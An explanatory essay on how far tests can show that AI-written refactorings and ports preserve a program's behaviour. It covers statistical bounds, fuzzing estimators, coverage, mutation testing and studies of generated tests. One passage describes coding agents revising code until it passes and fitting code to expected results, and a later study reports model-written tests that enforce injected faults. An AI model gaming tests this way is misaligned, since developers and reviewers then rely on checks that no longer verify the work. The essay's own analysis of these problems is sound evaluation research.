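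Time is easier to control. If the parcel program prints the date on its labels, a test recorded on Monday fails on Tuesday unless it supplies the same fixed date to both versions. Concurrency, in which several parts of a program run at once, is much harder to control. If two orders arrive together, the old version may number them either way, but a recording shows only the order that occurred. Test generators commonly discard tests whose results vary from run to run. This prevents false alarms but leaves the fewest tests where concurrent code is most likely to go wrong.

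A port can also change the form of the data. In Go, a list can be missing, which is different from being empty. The standard Rust list has no missing state, so a port has to add one. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model failed to do this when porting a function that validates bank payments. Oxidizer can detect the mistake because it converts recorded Go values to Rust and back and checks that they are unchanged, but it needs a recording in which the list was missing. Flourine generates its inputs in the Rust form, where a missing list cannot occur, so it would never test that case.

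Data types from outside libraries are harder still, because their contents are often private. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries*, have a language model write adapters that use only the libraries' public functions. For example, an adapter can move an encryption key from Go to Rust by saving it in a standard file format and having the Rust library load it. In six small projects, the largest with 498 lines, Oxidizer alone validated none of the functions that depend on such libraries. With the adapters and better guidance on which Rust libraries to use, the new tool validated about 96% of all functions on average, again only for inputs that occurred in the unit tests. Before using the AI-written adapters to compare the two programs, the tool checks them by converting recorded values to Rust and back.

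## What can passing a finite number of tests prove?

One failing test, such as the one at 20 kg, proves that the two versions differ. Passing the whole suite proves only that they agree on the inputs in the suite, for the effects that the tests compare, so any claim about other inputs needs further argument.

Someone can write a faulty program that passes a given suite by copying the old version, picking an input that the suite lacks, and adding a line that returns a wrong answer for it. This works against any suite, however large, that omits at least one input the program accepts.

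The best-known statement of the point is in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where Dijkstra (1970) wrote that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He had just discussed a computer at his university that had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A thousand modern processor cores, each doing a billion multiplications a second, would finish in about five hours. But for two 64-bit numbers, a common size today, the same cores would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years.

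The circuit would perform hardly any of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that convincing evidence of correctness must draw on a program's internal structure as well as its outputs.

### Why no tool can decide every case

A tool that reads the source code of both versions doesn't have to rely on sample inputs, but no tool can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever.

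For any program *M*, we can write two small programs that each accept a whole number *n*. The first always returns 0. The second runs *M* for *n* steps, then returns 1 if *M* has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. If *M* runs forever, both programs return 0 for every *n*, so they are equivalent. If *M* stops, they differ for every large enough *n*. A tool that could always decide whether two programs are equivalent could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

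Suppose *M* stops at step 5,000,000. A suite that tries every number from 1 to 4,999,999 will pass, exactly as it would if *M* ran forever, but the test for 5,000,000 would fail.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but verification tools can sometimes prove that a particular refactoring preserves behaviour. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. This makes little practical difference, since a single kilobyte can hold 2<sup>8192</sup> different contents.

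### Programs that finite testing can settle

If the parcel program accepts only whole weights from 1 to 100 kg, and the price depends on nothing else, then 100 tests, one for each weight, prove that two versions agree. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on Dijkstra's remark, points out that testing can also settle part of an infinite range, such as every date within 10,000 years of today. A computer can quickly check those roughly 7.3 million dates. But if the result also depends on a time zone or a stored setting, the tests have to cover every combination.

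Tests can prove that two polynomials are equal without covering every input. A polynomial in one variable is a formula such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 5, and its degree is the highest power in it, here 2. If two polynomials of degree at most *d* differ, subtracting one from the other leaves a non-zero polynomial of degree at most *d*, which equals zero for at most *d* values of *x*. So if the two polynomials agree at *d* + 1 different values, they agree everywhere.

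Random inputs give nearly as good a result for polynomials with several variables. The degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of powers in any term, so *x*²*y* has degree 3. If the tester draws each variable independently and uniformly from *s* values, two different polynomials of degree at most *d* give the same result with probability at most *d*/*s*, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. With *d* = 10 and a million values to draw from, the chance of missing a difference is at most 1 in 100,000 for one test and 1 in 10 billion for two independent tests. This bound holds for any two different polynomials of that degree, provided that the arithmetic is exact and the tester draws the inputs after the code is final.

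Finite-state machines are a third exception. Such a machine stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in, for example "awaiting collection", "in transit" or "delivered", and that state determines how it responds to each event. If two deterministic machines with *m* and *n* states behave differently, they do so on some sequence of at most *m* + *n* − 1 events. For two three-state machines that accept four kinds of event, a tester can run all 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 sequences of five events from the starting state and establish whether the machines behave identically. Hierons and Harman describe a related result for stream X-machines, which extend finite-state machines with stored data. If the software meets certain conditions that make it testable, a known technique generates a test guaranteed to determine whether it is correct.

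All these proofs depend on a fact about the *new* version that the tests cannot establish. An AI-written version of a polynomial formula may contain an extra `if`, so that it is no longer a polynomial. A port of the three-state machine may count events in a single byte and fail at the 256th. The counter gives the port many more than three states, and no sequence of five events will reveal them. Somebody has to establish the bound by reading or analysing the code.

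### A clean run as a statistical sample

Without such a bound, tests can still provide statistical evidence. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) distinguish between using examples of two programs' inputs and outputs to prove that the programs are equivalent and using them to give probabilistic evidence of equivalence.

Suppose that the new version behaves differently from the old one on a share *p* of real operations. An operation drawn at random from real use passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent ones all pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the largest *p* that a clean run leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

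(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, more than 95% of such runs would have included a failure. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

| Random tests, all passed | Differing behaviour could still affect up to | At 10 million operations a day |
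|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 a day |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 a day |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00003% | 3 a day |

So 10,000 passes, which sounds like a lot, are compatible with 3,000 altered operations every day.

The 95% is how often the method would catch a worse program. It is not the probability that this program is good, which also depends on how often the AI model breaks things. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explicitly include the observer's prior belief about how reliable a program is. For an observer who starts with a particular form of complete ignorance, a program that has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing has an even chance of running for another *t*<sub>0</sub>. By the same reasoning, a program that passes 10,000 tests has roughly even odds of getting through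 its next 10,000 operations, which take 86 seconds at 10 million operations a day.

If the parcel program accepts only whole-kilogram weights from 1 to 100, the two versions differ on one value in 100, which is 20 kg. Random testing then needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of trying that value at least once. If the program records weights to the gram, the versions differ on one value in 100,000, and random testing needs about 300,000 tests for the same chance. In both cases, trying every value once would take about a third as many tests and would show for certain whether the versions differ. A tester who reads the code and sees the boundary at 20 kg can find the difference with one test.

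### How generated suites depart from a random sample

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of real use. Suppose one order in 50 is for exactly 20 kg, because customers fill their boxes up to the limit of the cheaper rate. The fault would overcharge 2% of orders, and about 150 randomly chosen real orders would probably expose it. A generator that picks weights uniformly, to the nearest gram, could run 10,000 tests and still have a 90% chance of missing it. If all those tests passed, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, although the fault affects 2% of orders.

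Most generators look for inputs that execute new code or cause crashes, rather than sampling inputs from real use. This often makes them better at finding faults, but it means that a clean run puts no bound on the failure rate in use. Google's comparison of two versions of giflib comes closer to sampling from use, since it included more than 30 million real image files. If those files were a random sample of the images that the library handles, the bound would be about one in 10 million. The 200 million fuzzing runs would not lower that bound.

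Tests also need to be independent. A tool might create 10,000 tests by slightly altering 50 recorded orders. If the fault depends on something the variants of an order share, such as the destination country, the sample is effectively 50 orders and the bound is 6%. A day of recorded traffic has a similar weakness because it may contain no month-end invoices.

Coding agents break another assumption by revising code until it passes. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions that each differ from the original on 0.03% of operations, and runs 10,000 fresh random tests on each. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Rerunning the same tests every time is worse, because the agent can fit the code to the expected results.

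Littlewood and Strigini raised this problem for human programmers, whose repairs can introduce new faults. The only way they saw to regain confidence after a repair was to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. For an AI-written change, that means testing the final version on a new random sample and making no edits afterwards.

Faster computers make it practical to run large samples of tests, but they cannot remove doubts about whether the comparison itself is sound. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that the trustworthiness of the test software and the oracle matters more as testing grows. If there is a 1% chance that the tests fail to compare the effect that changed, that chance is still 1% after a billion passes.

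### Failure rates too low to test

The same arithmetic limits what testing can show in practice about safety-critical software. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the 3/*n* rule, software would have to run for about 3 billion hours of realistic operation without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

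Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also asked whether testers could reach the required reliability faster by repairing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would make the program reliable enough for the ten-hour mission. But the remaining faults cause failures less often as the program improves, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For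 the other five programs, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Real projects show the same diminishing returns at much more modest levels of reliability. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure. This less than fourfold improvement took almost 12 times as much total testing. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. No ordinary test campaign would find such a fault, but it would appear about 200 times a year if a million computers ran the program continuously. A port of a popular library could contain many behavioural differences this rare.

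Most programs that companies port with AI have much looser requirements than flight control software. Some can also be tested much faster than they receive inputs in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for their one-in-a-billion target. They are pessimistic about systems such as flight control, which handle ten or more inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini likewise reject a single numerical limit for all software. Whether testing can support a claim depends on the claim itself, the confidence required and how much realistic testing is practical.

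### Estimating what a fuzzer has yet to find

A fuzzer's inputs are a sample of what the fuzzer can produce, not of real use. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposes treating them as an ecologist treats insects caught in a rainforest. Each input is an individual, and its species is the path it takes through the program, together with whether it crashes. If many of the species found so far have appeared only once, there are probably many more that the fuzzer has not yet found.

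The Good–Turing estimator turns this into a number. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If *f*<sub>1</sub> species have appeared exactly once in *n* inputs, the estimated probability that the next input belongs to a new species is

*f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*.

Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had followed 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained and the estimate was below one in a million. The fuzzer had found no crash. Because a first crash would count as a new species, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes the program.

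A team comparing two versions could record "the outputs differ" in place of "the program crashes", but the parcel program shows how this can mislead. After 1,000 random weights in grams, the fuzzer has probably followed both paths hundreds of times and seen no difference. No species has appeared exactly once, so the estimated risk is zero, although one weight in 100,000 gives the wrong price. The estimate of what remains unseen is based on rare behaviour already seen, and the wrong price is this program's only rare behaviour. For the same run, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.3%, which is loose but correct.

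Modern coverage-guided fuzzers also make residual risk harder to estimate because they adapt as they run. They keep any input that reaches new code and produce variations of it, so the chance of finding a given fault rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for purely random fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in this setting. An engineer who stops when such an estimate looks acceptable might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer.

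For purely random fuzzing, the estimate can instead be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, treat each piece of code as a species, so one input can discover many species at once. In their illustration, the 100th input enters a region with about 1,000 new pieces of code, and the Good–Turing estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that reached something no other input reached. Three of the 100 inputs did, which gives an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs, the new estimator's median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's.

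Estimates for coverage-guided fuzzing are still inaccurate. In the same study, one existing estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs, and the improved version of another was too high by a factor of about 30 on average. These estimates can help a team decide when to stop fuzzing, but they are too rough to support a precise claim about a port.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

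A failure rate is an average over the inputs a program receives, and an attacker can change those inputs. Suppose the new parcel program charges nothing if the weight is −1, while the old one rejected the order. No honest customer enters a negative weight, so a replay of 10 million real orders would pass with a measured failure rate of zero. Someone who discovers the fault could then enter −1 for every parcel and send them all free.

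Random inputs offer little protection if the fault depends on one exact value, which an attacker who can read the source code may find in an afternoon. A 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than half a million years.

Fuzzing helps because it produces malformed inputs that honest users never send, and it uncovered a memory fault in the old giflib. But Böhme notes that all the statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. Even for those inputs, a one-in-a-million estimate applies to the fuzzer's next input, but an attacker needs only one input that works and can send it every time.

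## How much does test coverage add?

A team that can't test every input can still measure coverage, the share of the program that its tests ran. A merge gate can require a minimum coverage, say 90%, as well as passing tests.

*Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and *branch coverage* is the share of its decision outcomes that they reach. Suppose a program sets the price to 5, then changes it to 9 if the parcel weighs more than 20 kg. One test with a 30 kg parcel runs every line, but full branch coverage also requires a test with a parcel of 20 kg or less, so that the program skips the change.

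*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) is stricter about decisions that combine several conditions. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If the cheap rate requires a weight of at most 20 kg *and* a domestic address, three tests are enough:

| Parcel | At most 20 kg? | Domestic? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg, domestic | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| 30 kg, domestic | No | Yes | 9 |
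| 10 kg, foreign | Yes | No | 9 |

The two domestic parcels would satisfy branch coverage, but they would not show whether the program uses the address. None of the three parcels weighs exactly 20 kg.

The original parcel program has one decision with one condition, so tests at 10 kg and 30 kg reach 100% on all three measures. They also reach 100% on the new version, but miss the change from "<=" to "<". If the AI model had written the same fault as a separate branch for parcels of exactly 20 kg, neither test would have run that branch, and the gap would have appeared in a coverage report on the new version but not in one on the old version.

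### Reaching, triggering and checking

To catch a difference, a test must run the changed code, use an input on which the two versions behave differently, and check the result that differs. These three steps are often called reaching, triggering and checking.

| Test | Reaches the comparison | Triggers the difference | Checks the price | Result on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg, expects 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Pass |
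| 20 kg, expects any price above zero | Yes | Yes | Too loosely | Pass |
| 20 kg, expects 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fail |

Coverage measures only which code the tests run. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out that a suite can reach 100% coverage without checking any results.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured triggering and detection separately in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. Their experiment concerns newly written code, not preserved behaviour. Five language models wrote Python functions from descriptions, some deliberately vague, and the researchers compared these with reference solutions. They kept only the 6,066 faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests could trigger. They then assembled suites from a pool of model-written tests so that each suite covered as much code as the whole pool.

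Suites chosen for statement coverage, which is nearly the same as line coverage, triggered 32.9% of these faults, and suites chosen for branch coverage triggered 38.9%. Both kinds of suite detected only 1% to 2% of them. Hamidi and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to the tests' expected results, which tend to match the faulty code's behaviour when the model has seen that code.

A merge condition that takes its expected results from the old version avoids that problem, but it still misses the faults that the suites never triggered, which were more than 60% of this deliberately difficult set.

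### Testing the tests with deliberate faults

Mutation testing measures all three steps together. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the test suite on every mutant. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the suite has "killed" it. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that some possible test could kill.

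For the old parcel program, with weights in whole kilograms, a tool might produce these five mutants:

| Change to the program | Tests at 10 and 30 kg | With a test at 20 kg | With another at 21 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| "<=" becomes "<" | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| "<=" becomes ">" | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| The limit 20 becomes 21 | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| The price 5 becomes 0 | Killed | Killed | Killed |
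| The price 9 becomes 0 | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| **Mutation score** | **3/5 = 60%** | **4/5 = 80%** | **5/5 = 100%** |

Coverage is 100% in every column, but the mutation score rises from 60% to 100%. The mutant in the top row is the same change that the AI model made. Before the model edited the code, the team could have learned that its suite would miss this change.

A mutation score estimates the share of faulty changes that a test suite stops, which a merge log does not show. The estimate is accurate to the extent that the mutants resemble the faults an AI model introduces.

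Even a perfect score covers only the mutants the tool produced. If the program accepts weights in grams, changing the limit to 20.5 kg alters some prices, but all four tests still pass. If it accepts only whole kilograms, the same change has no effect and produces an *equivalent mutant*, which no test can kill and which should not count against the suite. No tool can identify every equivalent mutant, because that would require deciding whether any two programs are equivalent. A raw score of 80% may therefore reflect missing tests, unkillable mutants or both.

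### Does higher coverage mean a better suite?

In the best-known study of this question, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes drew random subsets of the developers' own tests for five Java programs, the largest with about 724,000 lines. For each program they made 1,000 suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on), which gave 31,000 suites in all. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

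The study's main statistic, Kendall's τ, is 1 if ranking the suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by mutants killed, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Across suites of all sizes, τ ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. But larger suites tend to cover more code and kill more mutants, and τ was always lower among suites of equal size. For the document library Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, and for the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost 0.

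Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated a score that counted only mutants in code the suite ran. This score excludes the benefit of reaching more code, so it reflects only how well a suite triggers faults and checks the results. Among suites of the same size, the score's correlation with coverage was generally low. Stricter kinds of coverage added little, because they ranked the suites in nearly the same order as statement coverage.

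One weakness is that the study treated every mutant that a program's full suite missed as equivalent. For Apache POI, that was 35% of the mutants. Some of those probably did change the program's behaviour, and the tests failed to catch it.

At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) reported an apparently opposite result in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*. They compared suites across many open-source projects instead of drawing many suites from a few projects. Statement coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite killed, and adding suite size did not improve the prediction.

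Gopinath and Holmes later co-authored a re-analysis, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that holding suite size constant is a mistake. Developers write tests for code that lacks them rather than aiming for a set number, so coverage and the number of tests rise together. Fixing the number therefore removes much of the variation in coverage whose effect a study is meant to measure.

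Chen and colleagues instead imitated the way a team might select tests. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it increased coverage. These suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size, and they did at least as well as equally large suites chosen to kill mutants. Once no remaining test increased coverage, the best way to add more was to select them by the mutants they killed.

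In one experiment, researchers removed tests from suites that detected a fault. When the smaller suites kept the same coverage, they often no longer detected the fault, but when they still killed the same mutants, most still detected it. A team that trims a slow generated suite and checks only that coverage has not fallen may therefore miss faults that the full suite would have caught.

Together, these studies support using coverage to find untested code. If a suite runs 60% of the new version's lines, passing it provides almost no evidence about the other 40%, and adding tests for those lines is likely to help. High coverage is much less informative than low coverage, because the tests may not detect a change in the lines they run.

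Test suites with similar coverage can differ widely in how many bugs they detect. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a small comparison on 29 real Python bugs, in which model-written tests detected 20 and existing human-written tests detected 5. Average line coverage was 88.5% for the model-written tests and 84.8% for the human-written ones, measured over a wider set of 52 tasks. The model had seen the fix for each bug, so the result doesn't show that models write better tests than people.

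### Do mutants resemble real faults?

Mutation scores are useful only if a suite that kills mutants also catches real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. The study used pairs of suites that differed by a single test, so that only one suite in each pair exposed the fault. If mutants are good substitutes for real faults, the suite that exposed the fault should also kill more mutants.

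The existing rules for making mutants produced a suitable one for 73% of the faults. For about another 9%, the researchers thought better rules would help. In one of these, a program looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last. For the remaining 17% or so, they found no obvious rule that would produce a suitable mutant.

The effect on the mutation score could also be tiny. When the extra test ran no new lines, it killed only two more mutants on average. The study used 230,000 mutants, or roughly 640 per fault, so a test that catches a real fault may raise the score by only about a third of a percentage point. That would rarely change whether a suite meets an 80% requirement.

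Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found only a weak correlation between mutation score and detection of real faults among suites of equal size, mostly between 0.05 and 0.20. Chen and colleagues dispute this reading too. For one fault, 23 of 6,068 available tests exposed it, so a random suite containing a tenth of the tests had a 91% chance of catching it. With so many suites succeeding, the correlation could not exceed about 0.56 even if the relationship were perfect.

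Papadakis and colleagues compared the top tenth of suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. For the faults where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites had a higher chance of detection, by an average of 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 in the C programs. Mutants can therefore be a good guide to which tests to add, even though the mutation score is a poor predictor of whether a suite will catch a particular fault.

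It is less clear whether mutants resemble the mistakes of AI models. Hamidi and colleagues found that suites chosen to kill mutants triggered 32.2% of the faults in their experiment, no more than suites chosen for coverage. They suggest that models make different kinds of mistakes from people. But the models in their experiment wrote code from descriptions, and a model that misreads a vague description is likely to produce a different fault from one that mistranslates existing code. None of these studies used faults from AI-written refactorings or ports, which are the faults a gate on preserved behaviour needs to catch.

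### Using mutants to steer a model's tests

Meta uses mutants to direct test generation. Its tool, Automated Compliance Hardener (ACH), starts from a plain-text description of a kind of fault that engineers want to prevent. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe how it worked on privacy faults:

1. A language model receives a piece of code, its existing tests and an example of an earlier privacy fault, and writes a version with a similar fault.
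2. ACH keeps this mutant only if it compiles and passes all the existing tests, which means that the current suite would miss the fault.
3. The model judges whether the mutant really behaves differently from the original. ACH discards those it considers equivalent.
4. The model writes a new test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. ACH runs it on both, and also checks that it passes consistently on the original.
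5. An engineer reviews the test.

Equivalent mutants were common. A quarter of the mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests were identical to the original code, and many others differed only in a comment, such as one announcing a bug that the model had not introduced. These comments misled the model when it judged equivalence, and it recognised only 47% of the equivalent mutants. With an automatic step to remove added comments and identical copies, the combined process recognised 96%. Foster and colleagues attribute this mainly to most cases being obvious, rather than to great skill at judging equivalence.

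ACH processed 10,795 Android classes and produced 571 tests, along with 4,660 mutants that it classified as real faults. Each test catches a fault that the existing suite missed, but 277 of them ran no new lines. A generator that kept only tests that increase coverage would have discarded those 277. Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests at two events and accepted 73%.

All of these tests pass on the existing code, so a team could generate them from the old version before an AI model refactors it. But each test is only known to catch one particular mutant, and ACH produced no test for most of the mutants it tried.

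### Why aviation starts from requirements

Aviation is the main industry that requires MC/DC. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires it for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, such as the loss of an aircraft. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that the same requirement in the previous edition, DO-178B, might raise costs without improving quality, because they learned so little about a suite from measuring stricter coverage.

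But their experiment did not examine how the standard uses coverage. Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the software's requirements, then measure coverage to find code that those tests did not run. They must explain each gap. A test may be missing, or a requirement may be missing or incomplete. The code may serve no purpose, in which case they remove it, or it may be meant for a configuration that this aircraft does not use.

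A test generated from the code to fill the coverage gap would hide the problem. Suppose the AI-written parcel program contains an extra branch that charges nothing for a weight of −1. No requirement mentions free parcels, so tests based on the requirements don't execute the branch, and someone has to ask why it exists. But a generator that reads the new code can write a test that enters −1 and expects a price of 0. The test passes and coverage reaches 100%, so nobody questions the branch.

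In a refactoring or a port, the old version's behaviour serves as the requirements. A team can first run the tests generated from the old version on the new one and see which of its lines they miss. Some of these lines will be harmless, such as error handling that the new language needs, but any of them may contain behaviour the AI model added. The team can then generate inputs from the new code to reach those lines, as long as the expected results come from the old version. The old parcel program never charges 0, so running both versions on a weight of −1 shows that the new one does.

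## Do generated tests catch faulty changes?

Researchers can measure whether generated tests catch faulty changes by taking changes with known faults, generating tests and counting how often at least one test fails. Detection rates range from a few percent to more than half, partly because the tests were generated from different versions of the program.

### Tests made from the correct version

The experiments most relevant to a refactoring gate generate tests from a correct program and run them on a faulty one. In *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?* (2015), Shamshiri, Just and colleagues did this with 357 real faults from five open-source Java projects. For each fault, they used Randoop, EvoSuite and AgitarOne, a commercial generator, to generate tests from the developers' corrected code. They then ran those tests on the faulty code, as if someone had just introduced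 the fault.

Together, the tools found 199 of the 357 faults (55.7%), but this total combines the results of up to 21 suites per fault. Randoop and EvoSuite make random choices, so the researchers ran each of them ten times, and they ran AgitarOne once. Only 19.9% of the individual runs found the fault.

| Tool | Faults found in an average run | In at least one of ten runs | In all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
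| EvoSuite | 82 (23%) | 145 (41%) | 38 (11%) |
| Randoop | 54 (15%) | 93 (26%) | 28 (8%) |
| AgitarOne | 130 (36%), single run | – | – |

A team that runs EvoSuite once should therefore expect a detection rate of around 23%. Combining suites from several runs and several tools is an easy way to raise that rate. A gate that generates a fresh suite each time could also block a change on one run and accept the same change on the next.

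The tools missed 158 faults, including 58 for which no generated test ran the faulty code. For the other 100, at least one suite ran some of the faulty code and still passed. Results also varied by project. In the Closure compiler, which has many private functions that tests cannot call directly, Randoop's tests ran less than 10% of the relevant code, and an average run found about 2 of 133 faults.

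False alarms were common too. About 15% of the generated tests were flaky, meaning they could both pass and fail on the same code, for instance because the result depended on the date. Shamshiri and colleagues removed these before counting, but 46% of AgitarOne's failing tests still failed for reasons unrelated to the fault. Some called a private function that no longer existed. A refactoring that renames or moves private functions would cause many such false alarms.

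A later study by Almasi and colleagues tested EvoSuite and Randoop on 25 real faults from an industrial system. EvoSuite detected 56.4% of them and Randoop 38.0%, according to *On Learning Meaningful Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases* (2020). Both studies used ordinary bugs, but people may make different mistakes when they reorganise working code.

### Faulty refactorings

*Avaliando Suites Automaticamente Geradas para Validação de Refatoramentos* (Silva, 2018) gives the example of a function in an accounting program that looks up an account only if its number is not zero. A programmer moves that condition into a new function, a refactoring called Extract Method, but writes "equal to zero" by mistake. The code still compiles, but the program now skips the lookup for every account whose number isn't zero.

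Cordeiro (2021) injected Extract Method faults into Java projects. Hand-written suites detected 61.9% of the faults, EvoSuite suites 55.8% and Randoop suites 46.7%. These rates are well above what a single run achieved on the real faults studied in 2015. The difference would be easy to explain if most of the injected faults resembled Silva's example, because a reversed condition gives the wrong result for nearly every input, while the parcel fault does so for only one weight.

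Silva found that success depended on features of the code and the edit, and built a tool called RefAnalyzer to help developers decide when to trust a generated suite for this refactoring.

The older tool SafeRefactor generates tests with Randoop to check whether a refactoring has changed a program's behaviour. Researchers combined it with JDolly, which generates small Java programs, to check the automatic refactorings in code editors. According to Gheyi and colleagues, this uncovered 106 bugs in 39 refactoring implementations. Some of these bugs produced code that did not compile. Generated tests can therefore find faults that the makers of widely used software had overlooked. The count does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faulty refactorings SafeRefactor missed.

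### When the tests come from the faulty code

In October 2026, Charoosaei and colleagues studied a developer who submits a faulty change and has a language model write regression tests for it. They took 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, which are Python libraries for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They then made 60,780 mutants by injecting small faults into the functions that the pull requests had changed, or into neighbouring ones. Each mutant went through four steps:

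1. The researchers ran the project's own tests and dropped the fault if a test caught it.
2. A model that saw both the correct and the faulty function had up to eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. If it failed, the researchers dropped the fault, since it might not change behaviour at all.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, received the faulty code and the code from before the pull request, but not the correct code. It had up to six turns to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed.
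4. The researchers ran this test on both the faulty and the correct code.

The projects' own suites caught 58.6% of the injected faults they could run in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. These figures somewhat understate detection, because some of the missed faults don't change the code's behaviour. Of the faults that at least one test is known to detect, the suites caught 78%, 74% and 21%. Even established suites, whose tests were written independently of the injected faults, therefore missed between 22% and 79% of the detectable ones.

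The model wrote tests for 16,416 of the faults that remained, one test for each:

| Result on faulty code | Result on correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Pass | Fail | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Pass | Pass | Gives no signal | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fail | Fail | Wrong about both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

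Fault-enforcing tests, which pass on the faulty code and fail on the corrected code, were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed the fault. In one SciPy case, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so a call with default settings crashed, and the model wrote a test that passes only if the call crashes.

The ratio would be worse in practice. Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that failed on the faulty code so they could count them. Discarding those tests, as is usual, would have removed every test that revealed a fault and kept every test that enforced one.

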